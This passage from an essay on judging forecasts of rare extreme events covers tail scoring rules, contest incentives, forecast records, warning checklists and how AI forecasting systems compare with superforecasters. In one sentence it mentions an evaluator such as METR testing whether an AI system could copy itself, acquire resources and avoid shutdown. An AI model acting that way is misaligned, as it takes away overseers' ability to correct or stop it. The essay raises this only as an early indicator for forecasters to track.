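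In another of their experiments, the weights covered only the far tail, and the ordinary log score was much better than the weighted scores at telling a correct forecast from one with the wrong tails. A weighted score can lose useful evidence because it leaves out everything outside the region of interest.

Weather forecasters have enough data to use threshold-weighted scores. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses one to compare an AI weather model with a conventional one on heavy rain. An institution with forty questions about AI has far less data. It also has to set the threshold beforehand, because a contrarian would benefit if, for example, a city decided only after a flood that 7 metres was the height that mattered.

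### What no score can detect

Even unlimited data would not fully solve the problem. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with a badly wrong tail can have an expected score as close as you like to that of the correct forecast. The proof mixes a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the correct one. As that share shrinks, the expected penalty approaches zero, but the heavier tail still dominates the forecast's probabilities for sufficiently extreme outcomes.

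Suppose losses from some kind of disaster average $1 billion and follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of losing more than x billion is e⁻ˣ. A forecaster gives 99.9% of the weight to this distribution and 0.1% to one in which that chance is 1/(1 + x)². She puts the chance of a loss above $20 billion at about 1 in 440,000, roughly 1,100 times the true chance of about 1 in 485 million. Yet her expected continuous ranked probability score is only 0.000000026 worse than the best possible score of 0.5.

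The penalty is the same if she is right about the heavy tail and everyone else has missed it. So this score can't be used to punish forecasters who invent a remote catastrophe or to reward those who correctly see one.

Threshold weights don't help, because the proof covers them too. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules together doesn't help either. They suggest checking calibration in the tail directly, in two steps. The first compares how often outcomes exceed a high threshold with how often the forecaster said they would. The second checks whether the outcomes above the threshold exceed it by as much as she expected. A forecaster who predicts the right number of floods but always puts their height a metre too low passes the first check and fails the second.

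A contrarian who always predicts floods fails the first check quickly. But both checks need many extreme outcomes, and Allen and colleagues tested theirs on European rainfall.

The proof concerns the limiting behaviour of the tail, which few decisions depend on. Brehmer and Strokorb note that less extreme features, such as a high percentile, are easier to score. An institution can therefore ask forecasters for the chance of a loss above $20 billion, or for the 99th percentile of losses, and score their answers. It will still need many questions, since only one outcome in a hundred should exceed the 99th percentile.

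### Prizes and lotteries

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty if forecasters care about their scores, but most contests give prizes or status to those who rank highest. The Good Judgment Project, for example, named the top 2% of its participants superforecasters. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that someone who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

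*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win, although she is by far the best forecaster.

When only the best forecaster wins a prize, a small contest can reward people for understating the chance of a rare event. Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a 2% chance. If nine of them say 2% and the tenth says 0%, she wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 98% of the time. In a large contest, the incentive can reverse. If 60 people who all believe 2% say 0%, each has about a 1.7% chance of the prize. One who switches to 5% has a 2% chance of winning it alone, so she gains by making a contrarian forecast even though she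 believes the same thing as everyone else.

People do play contests this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, said he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, proved that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is:

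1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score here is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Suppose nine people say 2% and a dissenter believes 30%. Her chance of winning depends on what she reports:

| Her report | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Overall, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 14.7% | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 19.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% |

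Honesty is her best choice, but it gains her less than one percentage point over copying the others. That might not be enough for a forecaster who worries about her reputation. The contrarian who says 90% still wins sometimes and can then advertise the prize. To limit this, the organiser should publish everyone's scores along with the winner's name.

The lottery is also poor at finding the best forecaster, because on a single question even a perfect forecaster has at most twice the average chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for many questions, which holds a separate lottery on each and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but questions about AI are seldom that independent.

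The lottery's original guarantee required around a million questions to pick a nearly best forecaster out of 100. Frongillo and colleagues proved that the same lottery needs far fewer. They also adapted a method from machine learning for which the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants. This method doesn't make exact honesty optimal, but any report far from a forecaster's true belief is a losing strategy.

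Another drawback for tail forecasts is that these lotteries need a score with a worst possible value. This rules out the log score, which is more sensitive to rare events.

Exaggeration can also help someone who only wants an accurate average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of forecasts from a contest with distorted incentives is more accurate than the average of honest forecasts, presumably because exaggeration has the same effect as extremizing the average. They reply that better pooling methods beat simple averages in practice and can use honest forecasts.

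### Records that include the misses

A contrarian with no special insight can build a reputation by making many long-shot forecasts and advertising the ones that succeed. If she predicts forty independent events that each have a 2% chance, there is a 55% chance that at least one will happen. Suppose she gave each event a 50% chance and one of them happened. Her average Brier score would be 0.25, about ten times worse than the 0.024 of someone who said 2% every time. Scoring all forty forecasts makes this difference clear, but a list of famous successes would include her and leave out the more accurate forecaster.

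AI Forecast Ledger has some of the features a good record needs. It states how it will grade each forecast, links to dated evidence, keeps a history of changes to its verdicts and excludes unresolved forecasts from its totals. Two AI models check its verdicts independently. When it withdrew its first grading of Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists to check it again, it recorded the withdrawal in the public history.

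But the site chooses what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and by September 2026 it had logged only eleven. Its success rate of one in five is therefore weak evidence about bold AI forecasts in general. People make loud predictions partly because those predictions are extreme, and a quiet forecaster who gave sensible probabilities for the same events would not appear in its log.

To build a more useful record, an organiser would start with a list of questions and ask every forecaster for a probability on each, including those where she expects nothing unusual. The organiser would also store the consensus on the day of each forecast. Without it, nobody can later tell whether a successful forecast was bold, a problem Muehlhauser met with forecasts from the 1960s. A contrarian could still skip questions where she expects to do badly. The organiser can discourage this by scoring each blank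 as if she had forecast the consensus, or something slightly worse.

### Publishing disagreement

Publishing the spread of forecasts beside the median takes little effort, but the numbers can still mislead without the reasons behind them. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from LEAP on when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group but noted that people disagreed about how much the achievement would matter.

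Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* compares the post with the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the reasons it quotes change the meaning of the medians. Some superforecasters expected an early AI win because the test used human forecasts from a single round in 2024, included many questions about weather, sport and finance, and gave AI systems frequent attempts. They were forecasting a test result, and several doubted that a win would show AI to be the better forecaster.

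An institution could publish the median, size and main reasons of any group whose forecasts stand apart. This would let contrarians get attention simply by disagreeing. But publishing dissent by group, without names, would remove much of the personal publicity that made independent economists exaggerate. The institution could also ask dissenters for something others can check.

Early indicators are one such check. Suppose the main group on a panel gives rapid AI progress by 2035 a 3% chance, and a smaller group of dissenters gives it 30%. Both groups then estimate the chance of an earlier sign, such as AI companies reaching a certain revenue by 2028. The main group says 20% and the dissenters say 80%. A reader who had trusted both groups equally should favour the dissenters by four to one if the sign appears, and the main group by four to one if it doesn't.

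A contrarian would prefer a sign that everyone expects, because they could present its appearance as a successful prediction. If the main group had given the sign a 75% chance instead of 20%, its appearance would favour the dissenters by only 1.07 to one. The panel therefore has to record both groups' probabilities in advance.

The participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk worked together to find such indicators. One question was whether an evaluator such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Because both sides help choose the questions, neither can easily fill the list with indicators that favor its own view. The exercise barely changed anyone's forecast, but it gave both sides something to check long before 2100.

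### Surprisingly popular answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find informed minorities without past scores. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who knew the capital is Harrisburg expected to be outvoted, because they could guess the majority's mistake. As a result, "no" received more votes than the group had predicted, so the method chose it.

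Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. In the test most relevant to extreme forecasts, people guessed the prices of modern artworks. Few paintings sell for more than $30,000, so people tended to guess low. For a painting worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive paintings are rare, and the vote in effect counted that fact once for each person. The method accepted a high price once about 25% of the voters supported it.

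A panel can make the same mistake by relying on a low base rate for AI breakthroughs. But the minority in these experiments often had a fact that the others lacked, such as the name of the capital. In disputes about AI, the two sides have mostly seen the same benchmark scores and know each other's views well, so both can predict the vote accurately and neither answer will be surprisingly popular.

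Contrarians can also manipulate the method. Suppose 16 people on a panel of 20 vote no and predict 20% yes votes, and the other four vote yes and predict 30%. The average prediction is 22% and the actual share of yes votes is 20%, so the method chooses no. If the four yes voters dishonestly predict 0%, the average falls to 16% and the method chooses yes. Prelec and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest paying panellists for accurate vote predictions.

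The surprisingly popular method is especially fragile for rare events. If a panel of 100 expects one yes vote and gets two, the method picks "yes" because it got more votes than expected, even though a single contrarian may have cast the extra vote. It also gives no probability, so a decision-maker can't use it to distinguish a 2.3% chance from an 8.6% chance. An institution could still use it to find questions where a minority may know something, and then ask that minority for its evidence.

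### Checklists for warnings

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House officials, studied experts who foresaw disasters and were ignored, including people who warned about Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's fraud. From these cases they drew a list of signs that a warning deserves attention. Some concern the forecaster, who should be a proven expert, reason from data and question accepted views. Others concern the audience, who may, for example, dismiss a warning because nothing like it has happened before or because no single official is responsible for responding.

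The main objection to the checklist is that the past cases were all warnings that proved correct. Suppose one warning in fifty is sound, and 80% of sound warnings pass the checklist. If 40% of false warnings also pass, a warning that passes has only a 4% chance of being sound. If just 4% of false warnings pass, the chance is 29%. To estimate the actual pass rate for false warnings, someone would have to test the checklist on a large set of warnings that proved false.

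The bank analyst Meredith Whitney, one of the book's own examples, became famous for warning in 2007 that Citigroup was short of capital. In late 2010 she forecast 50 to 100 large defaults on American municipal bonds, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but no such wave followed. She had the same expertise and willingness to disagree both times, so a checklist about the forecaster would have been little help in telling the two warnings apart.

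Contrarians can easily meet some of the criteria, because anyone can make an outlandish claim and point to the critics who reject it. Data and relevant expertise are harder to fake, so an institution could reasonably use those criteria to decide which warnings to investigate. It would still need another way to estimate how likely each warning is to come true.

### Acting without believing

A decision-maker doesn't have to settle who is right before acting. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worth taking if:

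probability > cost of protection / loss avoided

Suppose an online mathematics contest would lose $1 million if AI systems could win it, and $50,000 of new safeguards would prevent the loss. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 5%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold, and at that probability the safeguards would save only $23,000 on average. At the domain experts' 8.6%, they would save $86,000 on average and be worth buying.

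An organiser who is unsure between the two figures can take a weighted average, and should pay for the safeguards if she gives the experts' figure more than about 43% of the weight. She may also find a cheaper measure. If $10,000 of monitoring would avoid the same loss, it would cost 1% of that loss, and she should buy it on either forecast without needing to resolve the disagreement.

Even if she is right to take the precaution, it will go unused more than nine times in ten, because the event has an 8.6% chance of happening. People will learn to ignore tails if an institution punishes them for every unused precaution, and to exaggerate if it praises only successful warnings.

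The rule is easy to exploit if the same person estimates both the probability and the loss. A contrarian who can't persuade anyone that a disaster has a 5% chance can claim that the loss would be a hundred times larger, which lowers the required probability to 0.05%. She can also raise her own forecast. If she says 60% and the consensus is 2.3%, a listener who gives her forecast only 5% of the weight will still end up above the 5% threshold. Different people should therefore estimate the probability and the loss, and the weight on a dissenter's forecast should depend on her evidence.

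### The size of the disaster

The cost-loss example assumed a known loss. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes yes-or-no bets from most real risks, where the size of the loss varies. Model errors and rare, very large events affect such risks far more than they affect yes-or-no bets.

Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 2% chance of costing more than $1 billion. Losses above that level average $2 billion for the first kind and $11 billion for the second. Power laws with exponents of 2 and 1.1 would give these averages. The expected cost from losses that large is $40 million for the first kind and $220 million for the second. If a tournament's only question is whether losses will exceed $1 billion, the correct forecast is 2% for both, and a forecaster could give it without noticing that their expected costs differ.

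Taleb later argued more strongly that skill at yes-or-no questions can be useless, or worse, as a guide to managing such risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in 2022 that the superforecasting research was meant to help intelligence analysts give better probabilities, not to measure extreme tails, and so it needed questions that would soon have answers. They see the two approaches as complementary. Forecasters try to catch real events with few false alarms, while Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid ruin.

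They also point out that Taleb can't say how many false alarms are worth accepting without judging, at least implicitly, how likely the disasters are. They add that it is unclear how much the training that improved ordinary forecasts would improve forecasts of rare catastrophes.

Institutions can narrow the gap by asking about several thresholds. In the example, the chance of a loss above $10 billion is 0.02% for the first kind of disaster and about 0.16% for the second, so a question at that level distinguishes them. But nobody can check forecasts of such small chances against a few years of results. Institutions would have to judge them by the forecasters' reasoning and by data on similar disasters.

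### AI forecasters

AI systems could make it much cheaper to ask so many questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by the summer of 2026. The best of them, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. These questions often require judgment about one-off events.

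The institute's test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data show no clear difference between them, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it must estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

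Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone, though teams usually do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. It also doubts that some questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need much judgment. Its most important objection for tails is that AI systems may be copying the market. In an earlier test by the institute, forecasts from the older model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. If the best current systems also follow market prices closely, they will miss whatever the market misses.

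A *Financial Times* test of forecasts of American interest-rate decisions somewhat supports this worry. The AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment notes that superforecasters beat both in September 2025 by putting the chance of a rate cut at 100%, when the market was in the low 90s. That is an odd example of skill at judging tails, because moving from 93% to 100% improves the log score by 0.07 if the cut happens and makes it infinitely bad if it doesn't.

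There is little direct evidence on how AI systems handle rare or unprecedented events. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports two systems' forecasts of whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. For a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, the systems gave 1% and 2.2%. That difference is small, but it would reverse a decision with a cost-loss ratio of 1.5%. The essay's author, who supports such a treaty, suspected that the question was too unlike the ones used to test the systems. He admitted that he was rejecting their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

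Claude's 0.05% forecast for a proof like that of the Riemann hypothesis is another reason for caution. Many forecasting systems also run on the same few models, so ten of them agreeing on 1% may be little more informative than a single forecast. And a company can enter many versions of its system, some of which make more extreme forecasts than others. If twenty versions each have an independent 5% chance of reaching the top of a leaderboard by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

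The practical advantage of AI systems is that they can make many forecasts. The colds forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. An institution could ask such a system thousands of questions, each at several thresholds, and keep every answer. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about quantiles to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which would allow a direct check of how well systems forecast tails. On 1,000 independent questions, about 50 outcomes should fall above a well-calibrated system's 95th percentile, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 14. If 100 did, it would be easy to tell that the system's tails were too thin. Only about one outcome should fall above the 99.9th percentile, which is too few to reveal a similar error there.
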